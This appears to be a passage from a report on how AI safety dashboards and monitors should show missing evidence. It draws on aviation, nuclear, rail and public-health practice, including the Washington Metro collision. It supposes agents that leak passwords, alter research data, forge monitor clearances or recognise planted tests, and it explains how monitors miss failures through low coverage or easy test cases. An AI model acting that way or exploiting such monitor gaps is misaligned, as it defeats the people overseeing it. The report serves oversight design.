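All nine people who had stocks hidden from them had trouble comparing alternatives, and six said they couldn't work out which stocks or figures were missing. They often had to abandon their original plan. Those who saw the estimates tended to keep to their plan, and could check whether an estimate fitted the general pattern before deciding whether to trust it. One said that including a stock with a missing figure was at least a conscious choice.

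A dashboard that shows "1 of 6 checks incomplete" has the same weakness as the note in the corner, because the reviewer still has to find out which check is incomplete. A missing deception test could be a reason to stop a release, while a missing formatting test probably wouldn't be.

Showing the estimates did not seem to make the task more demanding. On a scale of 1 to 10, people rated its mental demand at 7.3 with estimates and 8.2 without, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of nine. Five people across the two groups wanted to see details about missing figures only on request. Four of those who saw error bars wanted a stated confidence level for the range. The bars showed one standard deviation, a measure of spread, but the chart did not explain this.

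The people who saw estimates were more confident in their choices, but the study did not establish that they chose better stocks. More confidence could be a bad sign in a release review, because the right response to a missing test may be to delay the decision.

*Effects of Visualizing Missing Data* (Andreasson and Riveiro, 2014) compared three ways of showing missing data to people making decisions: an empty space, a fuzzy image, and an empty space with an explanation. Worryingly, the explanation led to significantly more confidence than the fuzzy image, and to the most risky choices of the three. Participants also liked this design best, according to Alsufyani and colleagues.

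A tile that reads "Not run: sandbox did not start" shows a gap and explains it. This gives the reviewer far more information than a tick would, but the explanation might also make the gap sound like a minor technical fault. The experiment shows that a label people prefer can lead to less caution than one they dislike. It doesn't establish why people took more risks, and a risky choice isn't always a bad one.

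### Catching a bus

Displays that help people estimate a probability may not help them act on it. *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023) treats estimating and acting as separate tasks and tests the same displays on both. One display is the quantile dotplot, which replaces a probability curve with a stack of equally likely dots. In a plot with 20 dots, each dot stands for a 5% chance, so a reader can estimate a probability by counting. A 95% interval is harder to use this way because it shows the range of likely outcomes but not the chance of any particular one.

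In 2018, Fernandes and colleagues tested how displays of uncertainty affect decisions about when to leave for a bus stop. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) describes and reanalyses their experiment. Each participant made 40 decisions, with buses arriving 0 to 30 minutes later. Some saw only a single predicted time. Others saw a text description of the chances, an interval, a density plot, a quantile dotplot, or a cumulative curve showing the probability that the bus would have arrived by each minute. The quantile dotplots and cumulative curves improved decisions.

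According to the reanalysis, every bus in the experiment had a different average arrival time, and each average matched only one pattern of uncertainty. A perfectly rational reader who knew all the patterns could therefore have identified the right one from the single predicted time and made the best decision without any uncertainty display. Since the dotplots and curves added no information for that reader, they must have helped real people by making the uncertainty easier to read.

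Even an ideal reader couldn't tell row A's evidence from row B's by their ticks, so a dotplot would add information as well as make the rows easier to read.

A dashboard could use the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend to draw 20 dots in each row, showing the failure rates that are still plausible. In row B, 16 of the 20 dots would lie above the developer's 1% threshold, while none would in row A. A reviewer could see the difference without knowing any formula, but the dots would not show whether the runs were too similar to each other or unlike real use.

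Colour can also show uncertainty. A value-suppressing palette uses fewer colours as uncertainty grows, so reliable results might range from green to red while very uncertain ones are all the same grey. A test with no failures in three runs would then look the same as a test with one failure in three. Sarma and colleagues left these palettes out of their experiment because their charts showed the uncertain values by position, not colour. Status tiles show results by colour, so these palettes would suit them better, but the experiment gives no evidence about how well they would work there.

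### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

A company may hesitate to show gaps because it expects customers or regulators to trust it less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website that tested whether expressing uncertainty reduces trust. Participants read short news-style texts about topics such as climate change and immigration. Some texts expressed uncertainty in words or as a numerical range. Giving a range had only a minor effect on trust. People's existing beliefs about a topic affected whether they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

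Later work supports this for numerical ranges. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics. Showing a range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it did not affect how trustworthy people found the source. This would be close to ideal for a safety dashboard, since the operator should trust a score from 20 runs less without concluding that the company is dishonest.

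Older studies had more mixed results. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes several studies in which people read about environmental health risks. Across these studies, 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as the opposite. In focus groups about breast cancer screening, a confidence interval confused women in the less-educated groups and reduced their trust in the information, but women in the more-educated groups were more accepting of it. Compared with a member of the public who looks up a model's safety score, a regulator's analyst is probably closer to the more-educated groups.

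Labeling evidence as weak can change people's conclusions more than giving a range. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, showed 2,140 Americans an infographic about whether eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. Compared with people who saw the same evidence with no label, people who were told its quality was "low" found it less trustworthy and thought eye protection was less effective.

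The difference in trust was small, at 0.25 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one without the label would trust the evidence more about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. The difference still shows that people didn't assume the evidence was weak when nobody told them, much as receivers in the hidden-number game weren't suspicious enough of a blank message.

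None of these trust experiments examined how people respond when a company admits that it never ran a test. A customer might reasonably be more suspicious of that admission than of a wide range, especially if the company chose not to run the test.

### From charts to status tiles

The experiments mostly test how people interpret a gap once they know about it. Song and Szafir showed participants an example of every design beforehand and explained that the values filled in for missing data were guesses. Sarma and colleagues also gave a tutorial. Participants then looked at one chart at a time and answered a question about it. An on-call engineer may have to find one grey tile among hundreds during an incident, and the experiments provide very little evidence about whether they would notice it.

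Participants were also under little or no time pressure. Song and Szafir asked for quick answers but did not use response times as a measure, and the people choosing stocks could take as long as they wanted. Counting dots or checking an estimate against a trend is much less likely to help someone who has two seconds for each row. A hurried reader should find a plain label such as "Not run" easier to understand than a density plot, because the label takes only a glance, but these studies did not compare the two.

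The stock study took about an hour, so it can't show how operators would respond to a "No data" tile after seeing it every day for months. They could stop treating a grey tile as a warning if it is nearly always harmless, as happened with the hot pipe at Three Mile Island.

Another difference is why the data are missing. Song and Szafir deleted values at random, and in Sarma and colleagues' charts, the visible groups explained which values were more likely to be missing. In both cases, software could estimate the missing values fairly well. Sarma and colleagues deliberately excluded the harder case, in which the remaining data can't explain why values are missing. AI evaluations may well fall into that case, for instance when a grader refuses to score the most dangerous answers. An error bar around an estimate based on the scored answers would not correct for the missing ones.

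A status tile may work better than the charts in one respect. Most of the chart studies required participants to answer from whatever data remained, but a release reviewer can often refuse to decide until somebody runs the missing test. A tile showing that the test did not run therefore gives the reviewer an obvious next step, unlike a gap in an hour of tweets. Whether reviewers would take that step probably depends on how much trouble waiting would cause them and whether they have the authority to insist on a delay.

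The exact rankings of error bars, gradients and colours are weak evidence for designing dashboard tiles, since they changed with the task even among charts. The mismatch between confidence and accuracy is more likely to apply to tiles, because it doesn't depend on a particular way of drawing a gap. A developer that tests a new dashboard by asking reviewers whether it is clear could choose the version that hides the most. A better test would give reviewers a screen with a known missing result and record whether they approve the release.

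## How can a screen show that its silence means something?

An empty alert list looks the same whether the monitor found nothing or stopped working hours ago, so it can hide a gap that a "Not run" tile would show. Engineers often deal with this by having the monitor report even when all is well, so that its silence becomes a sign of trouble.

### An alert that never stops

Many Prometheus installations include an alert called Watchdog. Its full query, given in PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts*, is `vector(1)`, which always returns one result, so the alert never stops firing. Alertmanager, the program that sends Prometheus' notifications, can forward it to an outside service such as Dead Man's Snitch, which contacts the on-call engineer if the alert stops arriving. According to Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog*, possible causes of a missing alert include bad credentials, a firewall or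 a misconfigured Alertmanager.

A heartbeat would have exposed GitLab's missing backups. The backup job would have sent a message after every success, and a separate service would have raised an alarm on the first day no message arrived.

The heartbeat has to reach somebody who will notice when it stops. Yellowbrick, a database company, includes Watchdog in its product and describes it as a heartbeat for the alerting pipeline. But Yellowbrick's *Always Firing Alerts* says the product sends the alert to a "null receiver", which discards it, to avoid unnecessary noise. An engineer who looked at the list of active alerts could see that Watchdog had gone, but nobody would get a page unless the customer had set up another route.

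The outside service can also fail. Airbnb's heartbeat ends in an alarm run by AWS, separate from the systems it watches. The system design site sysdesign-wiki points out that a fault at the outside provider would silence that alarm. Adding a second provider makes this less likely, but the team still has to trust some service that nothing else checks.

A bigger problem for AI oversight is that `vector(1)` uses no data from the system the team cares about. If a misalignment monitor crashes while Prometheus keeps running, Watchdog will still fire. FirstEnergy's startup checks had the same weakness, since they passed while the alarm process was frozen. A better heartbeat would come from the monitor itself each time it finishes a batch of transcripts. Even that heartbeat would look normal if the monitor read every transcript but never flagged anything.

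### Checking how much data arrived

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects records of patient visits from hospitals and other health facilities, which officials use to spot outbreaks. If a hospital's feed breaks, the drop in recorded visits can look like a drop in illness. CDC's *Are the Lights On?* describes a daily "Lights On" report that staff use to find such breaks.

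Staff first look for feed alerts, processing backlogs and unusual numbers of rejected messages. They then compare each site's visits with its usual trend. If there are fewer visits than normal, they check whether data have arrived from every facility. If there are no visits at all, they look for files that the system has not finished processing. They also question increases, since a site may have just connected a new hospital. If they find no internal cause, they ask the site's administrators.

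This is more informative than Watchdog because the staff know roughly how much data to expect. An AI developer could do the same by comparing the number of agent sessions that started with the number the monitor reviewed. For row D, the comparison would show that the monitor reviewed 12 of every 100 sessions. The two counts need to come from separate systems, because the monitor's own total leaves out any session that never reached it.

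CDC calls its report a cursory check. The report runs once a day, and staff judge which changes are large enough to matter, so they could easily miss a small clinic's lost feed in a large site's total. A file of the normal size can also be full of wrong data.

### When no light means normal

Many airliners follow the opposite rule, which designers call the dark cockpit. Airbus' *A330neo cockpit* (2021) explains that lights on the overhead panel, where pilots control the aircraft's systems, come on only to show where action is required. The idea dates back to at least 1982, when Garuda Indonesian Airlines received Airbus A300s with a "dark, quiet cockpit", according to FlightGlobal's *Airbus cockpit/control milestones*.

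In *Douglas Flight Deck Design Philosophy*, Oldale argues for the rule on the MD-11, a Douglas airliner. If the overhead panel is dark, the crew knows immediately that the switches are set correctly and nothing is abnormal. Oldale gives the example of a fault in the wiring that distributes power from one generator. On the older DC-10, this fault turned on ten lights, and the crew had to work out their common cause and then carry out 13 to 16 steps. The MD-11 shows one message, "GEN BUS 3 FAULT", and in automatic mode the crew has no steps to perform.

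*The dark cockpit* (Gandini, 2026) similarly describes how pilots in older cockpits memorised the normal range of each gauge and spent much of their attention confirming that nothing was wrong. Guidance from the US Department of Transportation (2013) reserves alerts for abnormal conditions that the crew needs to know about. The constantly lit alarms at Three Mile Island show why this is sensible.

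But a dark panel is reassuring only if something is checking the systems behind it. On the MD-11, computers called Aircraft Systems Controllers do this. Each has two automatic channels, and if one fails, the other takes over. If both fail, the controller puts the aircraft into a safe configuration and the crew runs that system by hand. Training slides from Airbus (2017) similarly require automation to indicate when it can't do what the crew has asked. FirstEnergy's operators had a dark screen with none of these safeguards.

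The lights also have to work, since a dead bulb looks exactly like a healthy system. Pilots can check them with a lamp test. FlyByWire Simulations' *Internal Lights Panel* describes a simulated Airbus in which turning a switch to "TEST" lights every warning light in the cockpit, so a bulb that stays dark is broken. The test covers only the bulb and its wiring, so the valve light at Three Mile Island would have passed it.

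Developers can run a similar test on a dashboard by sending it every status that a check could produce, including "skipped", "error" and no status at all, and seeing what colour appears. On the example screen from the start of this report, this test would probably have revealed that "skipped" produced a green tick long before a real sandbox failed in row C. The test takes a few minutes, but somebody has to repeat it whenever the software changes.

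The dark cockpit also relies on a list of faults that engineers drew up in advance. They know how a fuel pump can fail, and a low-pressure light signals most of those failures. Nobody has a comparable list for AI agents, so even if a misalignment monitor is running perfectly, its dark screen is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong than a dark panel on an airliner.

### Fictional bombs in real luggage

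Almost no bag at an airport contains a bomb, so a screener who would miss every bomb could work for years without finding out. Airports use threat image projection to measure how well screeners detect weapons. It adds X-ray images of fictional weapons to the images of real bags. The idea is older than airport screening. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, quotes the psychologist Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar operators and industrial inspectors.

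The software typically plants a fictional threat in 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. Otherwise, staff search the bag. The share of planted threats that a screener catches is an estimate of their sensitivity.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested how good this estimate is. They analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage.

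Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had odds of passing a covert test that were nearly 50% higher. But screeners found 79% of real items, a smaller share than they found of planted ones. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who scores 90% on planted images should not be expected to catch 90% of actual threats.

There are several reasons why planted images could be too easy:

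- **They can look fake.** In an earlier study, screeners at one airport judged about a third of the planted images to be unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that artificial-looking images could undermine the method.
- **People may remember them.** The average score rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have become familiar with the images, and the data can't separate the two.
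- **Hard cases may be too rare.** In the covert tests, the odds of finding an item in the most complex category were about an eighth of those in the simplest, so a score depends heavily on the mix.

Comparing individual screeners also takes many planted images. About 100 per person were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. In the last six months, when most scores were close to the maximum, the same reliability took 189 images. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) had already recommended combining data over time and using a large set of images that represent the real threats.

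Planted images are also meant to keep screeners alert. In laboratory studies, people miss more targets when targets are rare, and planting extra ones makes them less rare. But every screener in the airport data saw planted images, so the study can't show whether the images helped. They may even do harm if nearly every threat a screener sees is fictional, because the screener may then assume that a bag is safe as soon as the system indicates that it contains no planted item. Buser and colleagues recommend frequent covert tests partly for this reason.

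### Planting failures for an AI monitor

An AI developer could plant transcripts in which an agent does something wrong, such as sending out a password, and count how many the monitor flags. Flagging 59 out of 59 is enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the monitor catches at least 95% of transcripts of that kind.

The number of planted transcripts a monitor flags depends on where testers put them. Suppose row D's monitor has a sensitivity of 80%. If testers put 100 bad transcripts directly into its queue, it will flag about 80. If they scatter the same 100 at random through all the traffic, it will flag about 10, because it examines only 12% of the traffic. The reviewer needs the lower figure to judge "0 alerts", and testers who used both methods would see that the main fault was low coverage.

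Human reviewers need a separate test. If the monitor flags 80% of planted failures and the reviewers correctly escalate 90% of those, the system catches 72%. Testers can measure the reviewers' escalation rate by adding planted alerts to their queue. To look for omission errors, they can also include bad transcripts that the monitor has supposedly cleared. At the European airport's rate of 2.9%, a reviewer would need to read about 3,450 transcripts to see 100 planted ones, which would take about 69 working days at 50 a day. Planting a higher proportion would be faster, but it would make bad transcripts more common than in ordinary work, which might make the reviewers look more attentive than they usually are.

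Testing the monitor on easy cases would overstate its sensitivity, just as it does for a screener. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of blatant failures and 40% of subtle ones. If 90% of the planted failures are blatant, its test score will be about 90%. If 80% of the real failures are subtle, it will catch only 51% of them. With full coverage and the 10% prior from row D, a reviewer who trusted the test score would conclude from silence that the chance of a problem was 1.2%, when it was actually 5.2%.

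These numbers are invented, but AISI also found in its tests that a monitor's miss rate depended heavily on how testers generated the attacks. Replaying real incidents would make the cases more realistic, but the monitor's developers have probably already adjusted it to catch those incidents.

Planted cases that are easy to recognise have a similar effect. A human reviewer may notice that the transcripts always mention the same made-up company. A language model used as the monitor may also detect the pattern, given how often recent models identify possible tests, and might examine those transcripts more closely as a result. A high score also means little without the false alarm rate, because a monitor that flags everything will catch every planted case.

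### A railway signal that has to arrive

Railways have long used track circuits, in which silence means danger, to detect whether a train is on a given section of track. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) explains how they worked on the Washington Metro.

A transmitter at one end of the track section sends a coded electrical signal into the rails. If the section is empty, the signal reaches a receiver at the other end, which energises a relay (an electrically operated switch), and the system shows "vacant". If a train is there, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal before it reaches the receiver. The relay then switches off, and the system shows "occupied".

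So the system will also show "occupied" if the transmitter dies, a cable breaks or the power fails. Trains may stop unnecessarily, but they shouldn't collide. Engineers call this design fail-safe, and it is a form of failing closed. An AI developer could copy it by blocking every risky action until the monitor sends a clearance for it. If the monitor crashed, no clearance would arrive and the agent would have to wait.

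### The Washington Metro collision

On 22 June 2009, a Metro train hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. The track circuit under the stopped train was reading "vacant". Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train.

Five days earlier, a crew had replaced the part that fed the transmitter's signal into the rails. To get the relay to respond, they had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%. At that level, the transmitter's amplifier also produced stray pulses, which reached the receiver through the metal equipment racks instead of the rails. The pulses resembled the coded signal closely enough to energise the relay, whether or not a train was there.

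The circuit then missed almost every train for five days. Each train stopped receiving speed instructions when it entered the section, which made it brake. But it was normally moving fast enough to coast into the next section, where the system detected it again. Investigators found no record that any driver had reported the problem.

On 22 June, train 214 was following closely behind another train. It entered the section at about 25 mph, although the system would have allowed 45, and stopped entirely inside it. Train 112, behind it, had stopped automatically. After 39 seconds, the system sent train 112 a command to go 55 mph. A curve and a fence hid the stopped train from train 112's driver at first, and by the time she braked, it was too late. The NTSB noted that the system had probably stopped her train safely many times before, so she had good reason to trust it.

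Technicians had tested the circuit on 17 June, a few hours after the repair. The routine test uses a wire across the rails to imitate a train's axle, which makes it a kind of planted test case. The technicians placed one wire close to the transmitter, and when the circuit detected it, they concluded that the circuit was safe. After the collision, investigators repeated the test in three places. The circuit detected the wire near the transmitter, missed it completely in the middle and detected it only sometimes near the receiver.

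The Metro already knew about this danger. In 2005, one train had come within about 50 feet of hitting the train in front, and another within about 20 feet, because a circuit failed to detect trains in its middle. The Metro then issued a bulletin that required a test in the middle as well, but none of the technicians the investigators interviewed was familiar with the new procedure. The leader of the repair crew did recall testing in three places and getting a correct result each time, though the circuit's records were too erratic to confirm this. She also recalled that the circuit had detected the first train of the morning, but the records show that it hadn't.

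After the 2005 incidents, engineers had also written software to look for missed trains in old data. A four-car train takes at least three seconds to leave a section after entering the next one, so if a section turned "vacant" sooner, its circuit must have stopped detecting the train. The engineers recommended running the software once a month, but the Metro had no records that anyone did. Even a monthly check would have had only about a one in six chance of falling within those five days. After the collision, the Metro began running it twice a day.

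The control room's software raised alarms about the circuit, but it classed them as minor and deleted them after a minute, along with thousands of others each week. It could also remove a train from the screen without an alarm if every sign of the train disappeared for 30 seconds. This feature was meant to clear false trains created by faulty circuits, much as Grafana removes alerts for servers that no longer exist.

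The fail-safe design protected the Metro from a lost signal but not from a false one. An AI developer that requires clearances could likewise receive false ones if a bug makes the monitor clear everything or an agent finds a way to write its own.

### What each check can certify

The table applies the methods to the faulty circuit between the repair and the collision.

| Check | Result | What a pass certifies |
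|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | Would have passed: the circuit was still reporting | The process is running and its messages arrive |
| Lamp test | Would have passed: the display could show the circuit as occupied | The screen can show a warning |
| Fail-safe design | Did not help: a false signal arrived | A lost signal will not look like an all-clear |
| Planted axle near the transmitter | Passed | The circuit detects a train there |
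| Planted axle in the middle | Failed when investigators tried it afterwards | The circuit detects a train there |
| Comparison with the next section | Would probably have failed, if anyone had run it | The circuit did not lose the trains in that data |

The wire placed mid-circuit to imitate an axle can reveal a failure even if nobody knows what might cause it. The circuit's designers had not considered stray pulses, but the wire showed their effect anyway. Technicians later checked 1,482 circuits across the Metro for the pulses themselves. The pulses reached the receiver in 82 circuits, and in eight of those they were strong enough to need correction.

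Planted failures can also expose a broken AI monitor, whatever the cause. But a track circuit only has to detect trains, which a wire across the rails imitates well, while an AI monitor has to detect kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of yet. If the monitor has a steady heartbeat and catches all 59 planted password leaks, its developers can be fairly confident that it will catch similar leaks, but they still don't know whether it would notice an agent quietly altering research data.

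## How should a screen mark absent evidence?

Heartbeats and planted test cases can reveal that a check has stopped working, but a designer still has to decide what the reviewer sees when that happens. The dashboard could show the check as failed, give it a separate "unknown" state, print a sample count or interval instead of a verdict, or remove the verdict or the whole tile. Nuclear, aviation and health-data engineers have written different rules for missing or invalid readings, partly because a pilot who loses a reading has fewer options than a reviewer who can wait.

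### Showing it as a failure

The simplest rule is to show every check without a valid pass in red. Row C would then stop the release, and the designer would need no new colour. The rule also removes the incentive for a hurried team to leave a difficult test broken, which exists whenever a missing test counts as a pass or drops out of the total. Counting it as a failure gives the team as much reason to repair the sandbox as to fix the model. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly recommend that AI agents fail closed when it is unclear where an instruction came from.

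But a red row C would be false too, since nobody has seen this model deceive anyone. The reviewer might send the model back for retraining when the real problem is a sandbox that did not start. People find it hard to tell a fault in a system from a fault in the equipment that checks it. *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, a research review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes an experiment by Reising and Sanderson in which 44 students ran a simulated pasteurising plant and had to work out whether a fault was in the process or in a sensor. Three of the four groups got fewer than half of their diagnoses right. The best group had a graphical display with a full set of sensors, which gave them the most readings to compare.

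False reds do more harm as they become more common. Suppose a dashboard has 600 checks, of which 2 find real problems and 18 don't run for reasons such as a timeout, and all 20 show red. A reviewer who investigates a red tile will find a broken test nine times out of ten, and may start to assume that red means a broken test. The NRC review tells designers to ask whether operators could mistake an instrument failure for a process failure, and adds that mistaking a process failure for an instrument failure is perhaps more important. On a safety dashboard, that second mistake would be dismissing a deceptive model's red tile as another sandbox fault.

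The evidence on alarm overload comes mostly from accidents, such as those at Three Mile Island and on the Washington Metro, and from engineering guidelines. NUREG-0700, the NRC's guidelines for reviewing control-room designs, recommends grading alerts by whether the operator needs to act, and sending each to the people who can deal with it. It also advises against showing maintenance staff unnecessary fault messages, because they make the useful ones harder to find. None of this establishes how many needless red tiles it would take for a release reviewer to stop investigating them.

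For row C, the urgent alert should go to the engineer who maintains the sandbox. But the reviewer still has to see that evidence is missing, or they could be as uninformed as FirstEnergy's operators were.

### A separate state for "unknown"

NUREG-0700 favours a separate state. When a sensor or instrument fails, the display should change to show "that depicted information is not valid". The guidelines distinguish *invalid* data, which failed a check for accuracy, from *unvalidated* data, which the system could not check, perhaps because a second sensor was unavailable. Trained operators may still find unvalidated data useful, so the NRC recommends labelling it clearly and letting them judge. Row F resembles an unvalidated reading, because the old result may well hold for the new version but nobody has checked.

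Visible gaps may also reduce operators' trust less than false readings do. In a small study at the Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research programme, two crews handled simulated accidents with some readings missing or wrong. According to the NRC review, the faults usually confused the crews at first and slowed them down, and some led them to use the wrong procedure. The operators reported trusting the displays less when information was wrong than when it was missing. Two crews are far too few to measure the difference, but the result is at least encouraging for a company that worries about showing "Not run".

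A reviewer who sees only "unknown" can't tell what to do next. FHIR, HL7's standard for exchanging health records, uses codes to give a reason for each missing value. The table shows some of the codes from HL7's *DataAbsentReason* (2019), with possible uses in AI evaluation.

| Code | Meaning in a health record | Possible use in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| not-performed | Nobody carried out the test | The team left a test out of this release |
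| error | A system or workflow error made the value unavailable | The sandbox crashed |
| unsupported | The source system cannot handle this item | The test software cannot run the new model's tools |
| asked-declined | The source declined to answer | The grading model refused to grade |
| temp-unknown | The value may become known later | The test is still running |
| not-applicable | No proper value exists | An image test for a text-only model |
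| masked | Security or privacy rules hide the value | A supplier withholds a biosecurity score |

These reasons call for different responses. A reviewer can wait for a running test, but a refused grade needs a human grader. But the codes overlap. Row C fits both "error" and "not-performed", because the sandbox error kept the test from running, so a developer would need a rule for choosing between them. The codes also explain only why a value is missing, so rows B, E and F, which have values, need their own labels, such as "Too few runs", "Cannot fail" and "Different version".

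The screen should show in words why evidence is missing, since NUREG-0700 warns that people make mistakes when they have to look up codes. It should also show the consequence, such as "No evidence about deception", because explaining a gap led to riskier choices in Andreasson and Riveiro's experiment.

The main objection to an "unknown" state is that people may learn to ignore it, especially if it is grey. *Electronic Flight Displays* (2014), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on cockpit screens, gives a greyed-out menu button as an example of how to show that a function is inactive. Much other software does the same, so a grey safety tile could suggest that there is nothing to do. Amber may be better, but about one man in twelve of northern European descent has some difficulty telling red from green, so each status also needs its own word and shape. A designer can print the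 screen in black and white to check that the statuses can still be told apart.

A better colour won't help for long if reviewers report gaps and never learn what happened. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with students. The researchers made six changes to the tutors' screen. A filter for choosing conversations made the work more stimulating, and a way to share cases with other tutors created a sense of community. But the tutors remained unsure whether their feedback made any difference, and the researchers concluded that a new interface could not fix this, because the tutors had no way of seeing the effects. A dashboard could show reviewers the outcome of every gap they report, such as "Rerun on 9 March: 3 failures", but only if somebody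 reruns the test.

An "unknown" tile also creates pressure to relabel it. A manager with a launch date can change "Not run" to "Not applicable", which sounds harmless but, under scoring rules like XCCDF's, removes the check from the total. The manager can also benefit from relabeling a failed test as a sandbox error, which makes it less alarming. Someone outside the release team should approve both kinds of change, and the dashboard should keep the original label in the record.

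### Numbers instead of a verdict

The screen could also print the evidence instead of a verdict. Row A would read "0 failures in 2,000 runs, so up to 0.15%", row B "0 in 20, so up to 13.9%", and row C "0 in 0, so up to 100%". This puts missing, low-sample and strong results on one scale, and nobody has to decide where "too few runs" begins. NUREG-0700 accepts a numerical estimate as one way to indicate the quality of a reading. Kasneci and Kasneci likewise want interfaces to show uncertainty in a structured way, not a cosmetic one.

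However, the interval covers only the uncertainty from the number of runs. Row F could show the same 0.15% as row A, even though its runs tested the old version. Row D might read "0 alerts in 1.2 million messages" without showing that the monitor never examined another 8.8 million. In these rows, a precise number could mislead a reviewer more than a tick would, because it looks like the result of careful checking.

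If a dashboard shows only numbers, the reviewer must also decide what is acceptable after seeing each result, perhaps with the launch date in mind. A dashboard with 600 rows would require 600 such decisions. NUREG-0700 recommends that messages from test equipment "require a minimum amount of interpretation". Uncertainty displays have improved some decisions, such as when to leave for a bus, but the best design changed with the task. The numbers are therefore more useful beside a verdict based on a threshold fixed before the test.

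### Removing the verdict or the tile

The FAA guidance is strictest about primary flight information, such as speed and altitude. When the system detects that this information is lost or wrong, the display should "ensure that the erroneous information will not be used by the flightcrew". It can remove the reading or put an X through it. The FAA's examples of hazard ratings help explain this strictness. The ratings in this table are, from least to most serious, major, hazardous and catastrophic.

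| Information | Lost | Misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude (the plane's pitch and roll), on both pilots' main displays | Major to hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Altitude, on both pilots' main displays | Major to hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Required readings for more than one engine | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| All navigation information except heading, airspeed and time | Major | Major to hazardous |
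| Alerts to the crew | Major | Major |

A misleading display is often worse than a blank one because the crew may act on it. But the first two rows assume that a standby instrument still works, and losing every attitude display, including the standby, is also catastrophic. The last row most resembles a safety dashboard, and in that row the FAA rates the two faults equally in the general case. The ratings come from experience in certifying aircraft, and the FAA offers them only as examples. The argument for removing a doubtful verdict is probably stronger for a release reviewer, who can postpone the decision, than for a pilot, who has to keep flying.

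Removing the whole tile, however, can hide that a check is missing. A pilot will notice a hole where the altimeter should be, but a list of checks closes up, so without row C the example screen would read "5 of 5 passed". Grafana's vanishing alerts and the Metro's vanishing trains had the same fault. Garmin's *Appendix A (System Messaging)* describes a cockpit display that avoids it by putting a red or yellow X in place of any field whose data is invalid or has stopped arriving. The pilot can still see which reading is missing, though not which of the two faults caused it. A draft change to the FAA's *Electronic Flight Displays* clarifies what designers should not remove when they declutter a pilot's display, so the agency evidently sees a risk in removing too much.

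To show a row for a check that returned no result, the dashboard needs its own list of expected checks, taken from the release policy rather than from the results it receives. Every row should start as "No result" and change only when the dashboard receives a complete record for the current version. If the test software crashes before it sends anything, the row still shows "No result". The FAA recommends checking whether important data are stale and making the warning independent of the fault it reports. The processor that produced a wrong reading should not be responsible for flagging it. Likewise, the program that runs the deception test should not be the only one that can report that the test did not run.

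The tile and the release gate (the software that allows or blocks a release) can follow different rules, which reduces the conflict among the four. The tile can stay in place, lose its tick, and show "Not run" with the number of runs beside it. The gate can treat the same row as a failure, which stops the release, while the reviewer still knows that the problem is the sandbox.

### Should one unknown block the overall pass?

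NUREG-0700 covers a case similar to the roll-up, test equipment that combines several measurements into one "test passed" light. The light comes on only if every relevant signal is within tolerance, so a single unknown prevents an overall pass. If the test fails, the equipment should show which signal was responsible.

Suppose a missing result from any check blocked the release. With 600 checks that each have an independent 0.5% chance of not running, 95% of releases would be blocked, and reviewers would soon approve exceptions out of habit. With 20 required checks, the figure falls to about 10%. A developer should therefore choose a short list of required checks, let one unknown among them block the release, and show the other gaps without blocking. If either of two tests would be enough to support a claim, the developer should record that in the policy before one of them crashes. Otherwise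 the team can decide afterwards that the missing test wasn't important.

The roll-up should also not average over gaps. The NRC recommends identifying failed instruments so that the system doesn't hide a failure by averaging their readings with valid ones. The roll-up shouldn't replace the individual results either. The NRC review describes a display by Moray and colleagues that combined 35 sensors into one shape. When a single sensor failed, the shape became extremely hard to interpret, even though the plant was running normally. On separate gauges, the other 34 readings remained usable. A headline such as "1 passed, 0 failed, 5 unresolved", with the individual results listed below it, keeps the available evidence readable when some is missing.

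### Who may waive a missing check?

Sometimes a developer should release a model with a required check missing. The new version might fix a dangerous fault in the current one, while the missing check would take another week. A gate with no exceptions would keep the worse model in use, and staff would look for unofficial ways around the gate.

Nuclear plants have a similar problem when they take part of a safety system out of service. NRC guidance describes automatic indicators that supplement the paperwork for each bypassed or inoperable part. NUREG-0700 also recommends that a loss of redundancy stay on display until someone restores the redundancy, and that diagnostic routines bypassed during maintenance run again before the equipment returns to service. On a safety dashboard, a waived row C would read "Not run, waived until 17 March" and would never turn green, and the headline would also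 count the waiver.

Who may grant a waiver for a missing test is a matter of judgement, but it should be someone who will answer for any harm the test could have revealed, not the person responsible for the launch date. A second approver makes sense for the most serious risks. Skitka's experiment found no benefit from a second crew member, however, so each approver should write an assessment before seeing the other's.

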